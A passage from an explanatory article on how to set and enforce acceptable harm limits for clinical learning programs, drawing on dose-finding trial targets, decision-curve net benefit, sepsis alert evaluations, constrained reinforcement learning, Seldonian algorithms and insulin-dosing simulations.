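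Doctors on a single ward also differ in how often they harm patients. Suppose nine doctors each harm 4% of their patients and a tenth harms 14%. If they all treat the same number of patients, the average is 5%, and a program that just meets a limit set at that average does worse than nine of the ten doctors. The best doctor's rate isn't a safe choice either, because it may be low by luck. A doctor whose true rate is 4% has a 44% chance of harming nobody among 20 patients.

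The present rate may also be a poor basis for a limit. In Festor's sepsis records, doctors left very low blood pressure essentially untreated more than half the time. A limit based on that rate would let a program do the same, whether or not the doctors had good reasons.

Records can also omit some of the harm. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, as is usual in such research, so a patient whose infection nobody noticed doesn't appear as a missed case. The baseline may also shift once a program is running, because alerts can change what doctors order. A hospital using this anchor should measure its own rate before switching the program on.

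The current rate of a harm is a reasonable upper limit where the harm is well recorded and nobody thinks the rate is scandalous, although current practice is a weak argument that the rate is the right one.

### A rate that the profession accepts

A phase I cancer trial can't rely on current practice, because nobody has used the drug before. According to *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019), investigators instead choose a *target toxicity level*, the acceptable chance that a patient will have a dose-limiting toxicity (one too severe to accept often). They often set it between 20 and 35%, and some have gone as high as 40%.

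These rates are startling next to a 5% limit, partly because they are targets as well as ceilings. O'Quigley and Zohar (2006), in *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies*, explain that doctors expect no benefit from traditional cancer drugs, which kill cells, without some toxicity. A dose that harms almost no patients therefore probably does little to the tumour.

The target should also depend on the kind of harm. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2024), in *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades*, say that the target is relatively high when the toxicity is temporary, correctable or not fatal, and low when it threatens life. They cite trials with targets of 10%, 25% and 33%. Wheeler and colleagues add other considerations, such as the disease, the patients' general condition and whether they have other treatments.

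The usual figures of 33%, 25% and 20% have a less principled origin. O'Quigley and Zohar trace them to the older design that treats patients in threes. Investigators raise the dose until about one patient in three has a dose-limiting toxicity, judge that too toxic, and go back one level, where the rate might be one in four or one in five. If the custom had been to treat patients in fives, the standard targets might well be different. O'Quigley and Zohar concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary and needs input from clinicians.

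### The continual reassessment method

With a target in hand, investigators still have to find the dose that produces it. The older design never asks them to name a target, so the true risk at its chosen dose may be far from what they would accept. The *continual reassessment method* starts from the target and uses every patient's result to estimate the risk at every dose:

1. Investigators choose the doses and the target.
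2. Clinicians guess the rate of dose-limiting toxicity at each dose.
3. A statistician chooses a curve that can move all the guesses up or down together. A simple one raises each guess to a power *a*, which starts at 1.
4. The first one to three patients receive a dose no higher than the one whose guessed rate is closest to the target.
5. The statistician re-estimates *a* from all the patients so far, which gives a new estimate for every dose.
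6. The next patients receive the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target. Steps 5 and 6 repeat until the trial reaches its planned size or a stopping rule ends it.

Suppose the clinicians guess rates of 5, 12, 20, 30 and 45% for five doses. At a target of 20%, the best guess is dose 3. At a target of 33%, it is dose 4, because 30% is the closest rate to 33%.

Now suppose that six patients receive dose 3 and two of them have a dose-limiting toxicity. The value of *a* that fits this result best is 0.68, because 0.20 to the power 0.68 is about 0.33, the rate among the six patients. The same power changes the other estimates:

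| Dose | Guess before the trial | Estimate after 2 toxicities in 6 patients at dose 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 13% |
| 2 | 12% | 24% |
| 3 | 20% | 33% |
| 4 | 30% | 44% |
| 5 | 45% | 58% |

With a 20% target, the next patients get dose 2. With a 33% target, they stay at dose 3. A more cautious rule that Wheeler and colleagues also describe picks the closest rate that doesn't exceed the target, and at 20% it would send the next patients all the way down to dose 1. (This calculation lets the six patients alone determine *a*. Many trials also give some weight to the clinicians' original guesses, so their estimates would move less.)

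The target made a similar difference in a real trial of a leukaemia drug described by Wheeler and colleagues. The investigators had five doses and a target toxicity rate of 33%. After three patients took the lowest dose, 0.5 mg/m² a day, without a dose-limiting toxicity, the model's recommended next dose was the highest, 6 mg/m². The investigators were uncomfortable with that and gave 3 mg/m² instead. After 18 patients, the estimated toxicity rates at the five doses were 6, 12, 17, 36 and 53%, so they chose the fourth dose, 5 mg/m². With a target of 20%, the same estimates would have led them to choose the third dose, 3 mg/m².

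Another trial they describe, of a drug called rViscumin, shows how hard it is to tell whether a small trial hit its target, in this case a 20% rate of dose-limiting toxicity. After 37 patients, the estimated rate at the chosen dose was 16%, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 44%. What counted as a dose-limiting toxicity also changed during the trial. Patient 11's severe weakness counted at first. When patient 26 also had a dose-limiting toxicity, the safety committee met, reclassified patient 11's weakness because it had cleared up the same day, and raised the dose. The protocol exempted only nausea, vomiting and fever that doctors could control quickly. The committee may have been right about the weakness, but such a decision is much easier to trust if people make it before they know whether it will raise or lower the dose.

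Because the estimates are so uncertain, some designs also set how sure the investigators must be. The trial that Tighiouart and Rogatko designed has a target of 33% and limits the chance that each new dose is above the true maximum tolerated dose. This limit starts at 10% and rises in steps to 50% as the trial proceeds. It serves as a confidence level, and it gives the most protection to early patients because investigators know little when they are treated.

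*Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* (Wakayama, Momozaki and Ando, 2025) reports that clinicians still see methods like continual reassessment as a black box, and that the older design remains the mainstream choice. That is a pity, because choosing a target is the part of the method that needs no statistics.

It would still be a mistake to copy 20 or 30% into a hospital system, because patients in phase I cancer trials generally have late-stage disease and have run out of standard treatments. The argument that toxicity signals benefit also doesn't apply to most other harms, and even in cancer some doses later proved too high. Other fields can usefully borrow the practice of stating the rate in advance and lowering it for harms that can't be undone. They could also borrow the "indifference interval", a range such as 20 to 30% within which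 clinicians would be content for the true rate to fall, since giving a range is often more honest than giving a single figure.

### How much worse is one error than the other?

Sometimes people can't name an acceptable rate but can compare two mistakes. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, *h* the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have it, and *m* the harm of not treating one who does.

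expected harm of treating = (1 − *p*) × *h*

expected harm of not treating = *p* × *m*

The two are equal when:

*p* = *h* / (*h* + *m*)

The *threshold probability*, *p*, is the probability of disease above which treating a patient does less harm on average than not treating. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a missed case that is 19 times as bad as a needless treatment, which makes *p* 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. If a missed case is only four times as bad, *p* is 20%.

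The calculation also works backwards, from a threshold to the relative weight of the two harms. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, even if he has never thought about it that way.

Nobody can measure these harms, and *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on breast radiotherapy, makes the same point about most medical decisions. But any threshold implies a ratio between the harms, even if nobody chose one. A study of wound infections, *ΔCt-informed, calibrated logistic regression accurately attributes mecA in Staphylococcus aureus-positive wound specimens*, reports its results at a "neutral" threshold of 50%. The paper rightly states that this isn't a clinical recommendation,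 because a 50% threshold treats missing a resistant infection as exactly as bad as giving a drug for one that isn't there.

A more practical problem is that different patients and clinicians can have different thresholds, as *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* notes. The usual response is to try a range of thresholds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest thinking of the threshold as a preference and recommending a test if it gives the most benefit across a range of preferences.

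### Two cut-offs for the same patients

To compare options in this way, we need a single measure that counts both errors. *Decision curve analysis* (2006) introduced the approach behind the usual one, *net benefit*:

net benefit = (true positives / *n*) − (false positives / *n*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Here *n* is the number of patients and *p* is the threshold probability. A true positive is a patient with the disease whom the test flags, and a false positive is a flagged patient without it. At a threshold of 5%, *p* / (1 − *p*) is 1/19, so 19 false positives cancel out one true positive.

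We can apply this to a sepsis alert that Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, evaluated on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. The program gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and flags those who reach a cut-off. Sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits. With a cut-off of 9, the program caught 82.4% of cases, and 11.4% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. With a higher cut-off, it caught 60%, and 20% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Per 10,000 visits, that works out roughly as follows:

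| | Cut-off of 9 | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 242 | 176 |
| False alarms | 1,880 | 705 |
| Net benefit if a miss is 19 times as bad (*p* = 5%) | 143 | 139 |
| Net benefit if a miss is 9 times as bad (*p* = 10%) | 33 | 98 |
| Net benefit if a miss is 4 times as bad (*p* = 20%) | −228 | 0 |

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the lower cut-off is slightly better. If it is nine times as bad, the higher one is clearly better. If it is four times as bad, the hospital would do equally well with the higher cut-off or no alert, and the lower cut-off would do more harm than good.

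The score isn't a probability, so a hospital can't simply set it to 5 when the threshold is 5%. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk of sepsis. The hospital has to count what happens at each score among its own patients.

### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

This alert is the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version after its release in 2018.

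Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 stays at Michigan's university hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The hospital used a cut-off of 6, within the range Epic suggested. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model caught 33% of cases at that cut-off, and only 12% of its alerts were right. According to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), only 7% of all patients with sepsis both triggered an alert and had not received timely antibiotics. The model therefore added little to what doctors were already doing.

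These results differ from Epic's own partly because the two analyses defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise.

The 2021 figures also show a weakness in net benefit, which counts every false alarm as equally harmful, no matter how many staff receive in a day. Per 1,000 stays, the program flagged about 23 of 70 cases and raised about 158 false alarms. At a threshold of 5%, that is a net benefit of 15. Flagging every patient would have found all 70 cases but raised 930 false alarms, for a net benefit of 21. By this measure, the hospital should have dropped the program and sent an alert for every patient. No hospital would do that, because staff would stop reading the alerts.

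Epic released the second version in 2022. Hospitals can train it on their own records, and its designers addressed several faults of the first version. One was using antibiotic orders as a clue, since a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects infection. Wong and colleagues reported in their 2026 evaluation that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

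The second version is clearly better. At cut-offs that caught 60% of cases, 13 to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14% for the first version. It still performed well when the researchers counted only warnings that came before doctors had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. But the cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's cut-off, and Emory would get many more false alarms with Michigan's.

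The definition of sepsis also matters. Dutta and colleagues found that only about 6 or 7% of flagged patients had sepsis under two other common definitions, one used for hospital quality reports and one for public health surveillance.

In a 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues show that the burden also depends on how one counts alerts. They tested the general version of the program, without local training, at three hospitals around Boston, using the cut-off of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. When they counted each hospital stay once, there were six false alerts for every true one. When they checked the score every hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the ratio was 24 to one. A committee that approved a ratio of six to one might therefore underestimate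 how many false alerts nurses see.

The common worry is *alert fatigue*, in which staff who see many false alarms begin to ignore the true ones. None of these three evaluations of the second version measured it, and Tuttle's team suggest it only as a likely result. At Mass General Brigham, the lower cut-off flags 242 cases per 10,000 visits and the higher one 176. The lower cut-off would therefore lead to fewer treated cases if its extra false alarms made staff respond to true alerts less than 73% as often as they otherwise would.

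The evidence for muting repeat alerts is mixed. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing them for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues modelled the same pause, the program became barely better than chance at predicting who would soon develop sepsis. They think early false alarms were silencing later alerts when patients needed them.

### Asking people whether they accept the trade

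People can check any limit by working out how much benefit it makes them give up for each unit of harm avoided. The multiplier gives this rate for a learning program, and for a choice between two options, people can divide the difference in benefit by the difference in harm.

Using the lower sepsis cut-off instead of the higher one finds 66 more cases per 10,000 visits and adds 1,175 false alarms, or about 18 for each extra case. The committee can then decide whether staff should check 18 more patients who don't have sepsis in order to find one more who does. If its members would accept ten at most, they shouldn't choose the lower cut-off.

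They could easily choose the lower cut-off by accident. Across all its alerts, it produces fewer than eight false alarms for each case found, so it passes a rule of "no more than ten false alarms per true one". That average is low because it includes the easy cases, which the higher cut-off would have caught anyway. The check has to count only the extra false alarms for each extra case found when moving from one cut-off to the next.

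The same check works for a target toxicity level. In the five-dose example, a target of 33% instead of 20% moves patients from dose 3 to dose 4, and by the clinicians' guesses 10 more in every 100 will have a dose-limiting toxicity. If the oncologists think one more shrunken tumour is worth two more toxicities, dose 4 has to shrink at least five more tumours per 100 patients than dose 3. If they see no reason to expect that, the 33% target is too high by their own standards.

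A committee can test a limit copied from current practice by comparing it with the next safer policy. If the committee would gladly give up the benefit lost by switching, it has no reason to keep the present rate of harm.

These questions work best with counts of people. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a study of heart patients, reports what would happen to every 1,000 patients at thresholds of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30%. A committee can compare those results without knowing the formulas.

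Some trial teams run the check before they treat anybody. Wheeler and colleagues describe how the designers of the Viola trial, which tested two drugs in patients with relapsed leukaemia, listed the doses that their model would recommend after each possible set of results in the next few groups. The team could then adjust the design if clinicians would refuse to follow any of the recommendations. Their final rule was to stop the trial if there was more than a 72% chance that the toxicity rate at the lowest dose was at least ten percentage points above the target. Few people have an opinion about a threshold of 72%, but the clinicians knew how many bad reactions at the lowest dose would make them want to stop, and the team chose 72% because it made the rule match their judgment.

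## Holding a learner to the limit

Suppose a committee limits serious side effects to 2% of patients. A program then treats 1,000 people, and 20 of them have one, so it has stayed within the limit. But if all 20 are among the 50 patients with kidney failure, the rate is 40% for those patients and zero for everyone else.

A program can produce this result even if nothing went wrong in its training. If a strong dose does a lot of good, the program scores highest by using its allowance of 20 events where each event brings the most benefit, which may be in a single group. The committee could have set a separate limit for people with kidney failure, but only if somebody had thought of that group in advance. Before training starts, the committee therefore has to decide what its 2% limit applies to.

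### Five forms of limit

The usual constrained problem limits an average, but a limit can also take other forms:

| The limit applies to | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The average over patients | E[*C*] ≤ *d* | Patients average at most 2 hours of low blood sugar a week |
| The chance of any violation | P(*C* > 0) ≤ δ | At most 5% of patients have any low blood sugar in a week |
| The worst few per cent of cases | CVaR(*C*) ≤ *d* | The worst-off 5% of patients average at most 6 hours a week |
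| Each single action | P(*C*ₜ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, for every *t* | Every dose has at least a 95% chance of causing no more than 15 minutes |
| Each patient, compared with another treatment | P(*Y*(*a*) < *Y*(*a*′)) ≤ δ | At most 5% of patients do worse than they would have on their old dose |

Here *C* is one patient's total cost, E is an average and P is a probability. CVaR, or *conditional value at risk*, is the average cost among the worst cases, which make up a chosen share of all cases. *C*ₜ is the cost of the action at step *t*, τ is the highest cost allowed for one action, and δ is the accepted chance of a breach. *Y*(*a*) is how well a patient does under treatment *a*, and *a*′ is the alternative treatment.

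These forms can rank two policies in opposite orders. Suppose an even policy gives every patient 2 hours of low blood sugar a week, while an uneven one gives one patient in ten 20 hours and the rest none, so both average 2 hours. A limit on the chance of any violation favours the uneven policy, because only 10% of its patients have any low blood sugar. A limit on the worst 10% of cases favours the even policy, because its worst-off patients have 2 hours instead of 20. If short spells are harmless and long ones are dangerous, the committee should limit the worst cases.

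When a harm is a yes-or-no event, a limit on the worst outcomes can't detect whether the risk is concentrated in one group. If 2% of patients have a side effect, the worst-off 5% include all of them, so 40% of that 5% have the side effect whether it strikes at random or only affects people with kidney failure. To protect the kidney patients, the limit has to apply to each patient's estimated risk. The average risk among the riskiest 5% is then 40% if the kidney patients bear all the risk, and 2% if everyone faces the same risk. This requires good estimates of individual risk, which are hard to get for a small group.

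### A limit on every decision

Researchers who set a limit for each action usually apply it to the action's average cost. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) argue that limiting the average isn't enough when a larger dose makes the result less predictable as well as more harmful on average. They instead limit the *realised cost*, the cost that actually follows a decision.

In their model, the strength of a dose, *g*, runs from 0 for no dose to 1 for the full dose, and it multiplies both the expected cost and the random variation around it. The program may give any dose that satisfies:

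*g* × (*m* + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

Here *m* is the patient's expected cost at the full dose and κ measures the random variation.

Suppose a patient has *m* = 0.5 and κ = 0.3, and the limit τ is 0.4. Limiting the expected cost to τ allows a dose of *g* = 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the actual cost is as likely to be above its expected value as below it, that dose breaks the limit half the time. With δ = 0.05, the stricter rule allows a dose of only 0.32. Because *m* is unknown at first, the program uses the highest value consistent with its data and starts with even smaller doses.

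The rule can be more cautious than its δ suggests, because the formula also has to cover variation that doesn't follow a bell curve. If the variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, a dose of 0.32 breaks the limit less than 1% of the time, not 5%.

In Dragazis and Pacchiano's comparison, their method exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, while a method that limited only the expected cost exceeded it in 13 to 24%, depending on the limit. It is harder to tell how much the extra safety reduces the benefit, because they judge their method against the best possible one that obeys the same strict rule. They used no patient data, only synthetic data and data from ageing batteries, with electric current as the dose and temperature as the cost.

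Two of the model's assumptions would fail on many wards. The model assumes that a dose of zero does no harm, but withholding insulin or a vasopressor can seriously harm a patient. It also assumes that the harm from a dose depends only on that dose and the patient's current condition, but insulin injections overlap, so a second one can push blood sugar too low while the first is still working.

### Would the patient have done better otherwise?

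A treatment that is better on average can still leave some patients worse off than another treatment would have. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the share of such patients the *harm rate*. In their invented example, four patients each receive surgery or medication at two points. Surgery both times gives the highest total benefit, 30, but in half the cases medication would have been better for the patient. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and cuts the harm rate to a quarter.

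Nobody can see what the other treatment would have done for the same patient. Suppose 90% of patients survive on a new treatment and 80% on the old one. Everyone who survives on the old treatment might also survive on the new one, so that switching harms nobody. Or the 10% who die on the new treatment might all have lived on the old one. Both possibilities fit the same survival rates, so even a perfect trial can only show that the harm rate is between 0 and 10%.

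Li and colleagues fill this gap with an assumption about ρ, the correlation between a patient's outcomes under the two treatments. If the outcomes follow bell curves, the harm rate is:

Φ((*r*′ − *r*) / √(σ² + σ′² − 2ρσσ′))

Here *r* and *r*′ are the average outcomes under the treatment and the alternative, σ and σ′ are their standard deviations, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the treatment is 1 point better on average and both standard deviations are 2, the harm rate is 36% at ρ = 0 and 13% at ρ = 0.9. Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values for ρ, because it can't be estimated from the data.

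They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. A policy trained only on outcomes scored 6.06, with an estimated harm rate of 26.8%. With their heaviest penalty on harm and ρ = 0, the score fell to 5.10 and the harm rate to 6.5%. At ρ = 1, the figures were 5.07 and 7.7%. The size of the reduction in harm is uncertain because they report the same 26.8% for the outcome-only policy at every value of ρ, although that rate should change with ρ under their formula.

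Even with a reliable estimate, a strict limit on the harm rate could lead to more deaths. If survival on one treatment in the earlier example is unrelated to survival on the other, then of every 100 patients given the new treatment, 8 die who would have lived on the old one and 18 live who would have died. A 5% limit on the harm rate would forbid the new treatment, although it saves a net 10 lives per 100. People who take "do no harm" literally may accept that, but most committees probably wouldn't. The limit is more useful when doctors can predict who will do worse, because they can then give those patients the alternative.

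Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, have a more practical reason for comparing treatments. Some violations happen whatever a program does. For example, a patient may arrive with a blood pressure that is already below 55. As with any infeasible limit, penalising the program for these makes the multiplier climb without end, which destabilises learning. Vaskov's team therefore count only the harm beyond what a cautious default policy would have caused:

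harm = max(0, violation under the program − max(0, violation under the default))

They reject the simpler rule that a program should cause no more harm on average than the default, which is much like a hospital's rule of "no more harm than now". That rule lets the program do more harm in some situations if it does less in others. They also show that one can compare the program with the default in each situation separately, but each comparison still averages over good and bad luck.

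Their strictest version replays the same random events with the default policy in control. They tested it on a simulated rover with uncertain grip on the road and a simulated lorry parking with a trailer, and report safer driving than with earlier methods. A hospital can't repeat a patient's week with a different dose the way a simulator can exactly repeat a skid, so using this version there would again require an untestable assumption like the one about ρ.

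### Adjusting the multiplier

After each round of training, most programs adjust the multiplier λ, as in the example of the three hospital policies, by this rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*c* − *d*))

Here *c* is the cost in the last round, *d* is the limit, and η is the step size. Suppose λ is 0.5, η is 0.1, the cost is 3.4 and the limit is 3.0. The cost is 0.4 too high, so λ rises by 0.04 to 0.54. If the cost then falls to 2.8, λ drops to 0.52. The max(0, …) stops λ from going below zero, because a negative λ would reward the program for causing harm.

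This rule permits violations during training because λ rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit. Suppose the program won't change its behaviour until λ reaches 0.7. If the cost exceeds the limit by 0.4 in each round, λ takes five rounds to get there. With 100 patients in each round, 500 people receive a policy already known to be too harmful.

A larger step shortens this period but can overshoot. With η = 1, one round raises λ from 0.5 to 0.9, and the program may give up more benefit than necessary until λ falls again. The cost in each round is estimated from a limited sample, so λ varies partly by chance. Training can also end with the cost above the limit, as it did for one of Tessler's simulated robots.

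Violations in a simulator do no real damage, and Vaskov and colleagues note that researchers prefer this kind of training there because it leaves the program free to explore. For patients, it makes sense to train on a simulator or past records, then require the finished policy to pass a separate test.

### A program that can return no policy

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, build such a test into the learning program itself. They call these programs *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user chooses a measure of harm, a limit, and δ, the accepted chance that the program will return a policy that breaks the limit. In the basic version, the program then does the following:

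1. It splits the data, for example into 20% and 80%.
2. It uses the smaller part to find the most beneficial policy that it predicts will pass the test.
3. It uses the larger part to calculate an upper bound on that policy's harm, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. It returns the policy if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The program chooses a policy using one part of the data and tests it on the rest, because a policy chosen for looking safe in one set of records will usually look safer there than it is.

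"No Solution Found" may mean that there is too little data, or that no available policy can stay within the limit. More data will help only in the first case. Either way, the current treatment continues, which is a good fallback only if that treatment is reasonably safe. Thomas's team accept that small data sets will often produce this result, but argue that a shortage of data doesn't justify returning to methods that offer no guarantee.

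At a 95% confidence level (δ = 5%), a program returns a policy that breaks the limit for at most 5% of the data sets it might receive. This doesn't mean that 95% of the policies that pass are safe, because if a team submits only unsafe policies, every policy that passes is unsafe. Repeated attempts also weaken the test. If a team tries ten unsafe policies, each on fresh data and each with a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes. The team can correct for this by dividing δ by the number of policies.

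Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on records from 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance exams. Standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of about 0.27 points on a four-point scale. A Seldonian version with a limit of 0.05 reduced the gap to 0.03, but its predictions were slightly less accurate. A fixed penalty on the gap did almost nothing at a weight of 0.1 and worked fairly well at a weight of 1. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues published the peer-reviewed account, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, in *Science* in 2019.

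### How much margin the data require

To pass the test, a policy has to do better than the limit by a margin that depends on the amount of data. One way to calculate the margin is Hoeffding's inequality, which for a yes-or-no event gives:

upper bound = observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2*n*))

Here *n* is the number of cases in the test. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, the square root is 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. A policy can therefore pass a 5% limit only if its observed rate is at most about 1.1%, or 11 events. If the program keeps 80% of its data for the test, it needs 1,250 cases in total.

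This margin is so wide partly because counts of rare events vary less than counts of common ones, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for that. An exact calculation for yes-or-no events allows 38 events in 1,000 instead of 11.

Thomas's team had the same problem with simulated job applicants. A version that used Hoeffding's inequality needed around 500,000 cases before it returned a solution more often than not. A version that used Student's *t*-test, a common method, needed around 1,500, but the team calls it *quasi-Seldonian* because its failure rate is only approximately δ. If a hospital is simply counting how many patients who received the policy were harmed, the exact calculation is the best choice, since it keeps the guarantee and needs much less data than Hoeffding's inequality.

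Rare harms require many cases under any method. If nobody comes to harm in *n* cases, the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*, because a true rate of 3/*n* would produce a clean record only about 5% of the time. So 300 cases without an event show that the rate is at most 1%, and it takes some 3,000 to show 0.1%. If one event occurs, the hospital needs about 4,700 cases to show the same thing. (Hoeffding's inequality would require 1.5 million cases even with no events.)

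Small groups are the hardest to protect with a test like this. Even if none of the 50 patients with kidney failure had a side effect, the upper bound for their group would be about 6%. The hospital would need about 150 such patients, with no side effects among them, to show that the group meets the 2% limit.

These calculations also assume that the cases are separate patients treated under the policy being tested, but in past records, doctors chose the treatments themselves. Thomas and colleagues therefore use *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to records of treatments that the new policy would choose more often than the doctors did. If the new policy would choose a dose three times as often, each record with that dose counts three times. A few heavily weighted records can then dominate the result, so 1,000 records may provide far less information than 1,000 test cases.

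### Insulin and low blood sugar

People with type 1 diabetes don't produce enough insulin, so they inject it. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, and too much can cause *hypoglycaemia*, or dangerously low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues cite evidence that severe episodes can triple a patient's risk of dying within five years.

A numerical limit is easier to set for hypoglycaemia than for most harms, because doctors have a good unit for it and have agreed on numbers. An international consensus published in 2019 advises most adults with diabetes to spend less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL, or about an hour a day, and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL, or about 15 minutes a day. For older people and others at high risk, it advises less than 1% below 70 mg/dL.

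These limits apply to each patient's own average over time. If a clinic applied the 4% limit to the average across all its patients, a quarter of them could spend 9% of their time below 70 as long as the rest spent 1%.

Thomas's team tested a quasi-Seldonian program on the usual formula for a dose before a meal:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / *CF* + carbohydrate in the meal / *CR*

*CF* and *CR* are personal settings that a specialist usually adjusts every three to six months. For a patient with a blood sugar of 180 mg/dL, a target of 120, and a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, the dose is 10.8 units with *CF* = 12.5 and *CR* = 10, and 13.1 units with *CF* = 10 and *CR* = 8.5. For the simulated adult in the study, the first pair of settings was close to the best and the second caused frequent hypoglycaemia.

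The program started with a doctor's range for each setting and considered 27 narrower options, each covering a quarter of the original area. Because there were so few options, it tested them all on the same data instead of splitting it. It divided the 5% chance of error by 28 to allow for the 27 options and the doctor's original range. The limit was relative, in that a new option could not cause more hypoglycaemia than the doctor's range did.

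In 200 simulated trials, the program could find improvements with three to six months of data, and it never chose an option that increased hypoglycaemia. A standard learning program often did, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar twice as heavily as high blood sugar at the same distance from the ideal. By the 3/*n* rule, 200 trials without a failure suggest a failure rate of at most 1.5%, below the 5% allowed. But every trial used the same simulated adult, so the results are weak evidence about anyone else.

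The measure of hypoglycaemia is also looser than its name suggests. For readings below 6 mmol/L (108 mg/dL), the penalty is:

penalty = (6 − blood sugar in mmol/L)² / 5

A dangerous reading of 54 mg/dL scores 1.8 and a healthy reading of 90 scores 0.2, so nine readings of 90 count as much as one of 54. A policy could therefore add a few readings of 54 and still pass the test by replacing many readings of 90 with higher ones. A clinic using this method could avoid the problem by directly testing the time spent below 70 and below 54.

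### When the patients change

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether safety learned on some patients holds for others. They built a simulator that covers type 1 diabetes and type 2 diabetes with and without an insulin pump, in children, adolescents and adults. For each combination, they trained eight learning algorithms on a single simulated patient and tested them on nine others.

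The requirements included keeping blood sugar between 70 and 180 mg/dL more than 80% of the time and scoring below 5 on a risk index that weighs low blood sugar more heavily than high. On the training patients, seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements on average. The eighth did badly on both the training patients and the new ones. On the new patients, none of the eight met either requirement, and time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points for the seven that had met both in training.

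This was a harsh test. Few people would train a clinical program on one patient, and a program trained on a hundred would probably do better. Each training run also covered a single day, while the tests ran for a week, which may have made the results worse. Even so, all the statistical tests above assume that future patients resemble those in the data, so a program can pass a 5% limit with 95% confidence on adults and still be unsafe for children.

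Thomas's insulin program avoids much of this difficulty because it learns from the records of the person it will treat. But it needs months of data from each patient, and those data may be out of date if the patient is a growing child or has recently fallen ill.

Kwon and colleagues propose a *shield*, a separate program that checks each recommendation before the patient receives it. The shield predicts the patient's blood sugar up to two hours ahead and penalises any dose it predicts will take blood sugar below 80 mg/dL. The real limit is 70 mg/dL, and the extra 10 allows for prediction errors. If the prediction is too high by more than 10 mg/dL at most 5% of the time, a dose that passes the check has at least a 95% chance of keeping blood sugar at 70 or above.

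If blood sugar is already below 60, the shield blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrate. Between 60 and 80, it turns off the prediction check because small errors in that range led to repeated, unnecessary corrections. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made matters worse by correcting high blood sugar so aggressively that the patient's level fell too low, then recommending food, which caused large swings.

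For patients with type 2 diabetes and a pump, the predictive shield increased time in range by about 14 percentage points with two of the algorithms. The gains were smaller in the other groups, and for three algorithms blood sugar became more variable in patients without a pump. The shield makes a risky dose less likely but doesn't rule it out, so the 95% doesn't cover every dose a patient might receive. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make the predictions fail, and that the shield still needs testing on real clinical data.

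Time in range can't show whether a policy stays within the consensus limits on low blood sugar, because an hour at 200 mg/dL reduces it as much as an hour at 50. Before relying on a policy trained elsewhere, a clinic would need to measure time below 70 and time below 54 in its own patients, and report results separately for children and for each type of diabetes.

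## How results change when the limit moves

A committee considering a limit of 5% needs to know what would happen at 4% and 6%. Researchers find out with a *sweep*, in which they train or test the same system at a range of limits and compare the results. Festor's team did something similar when they varied the blood-pressure cut-off in their sepsis scenarios.

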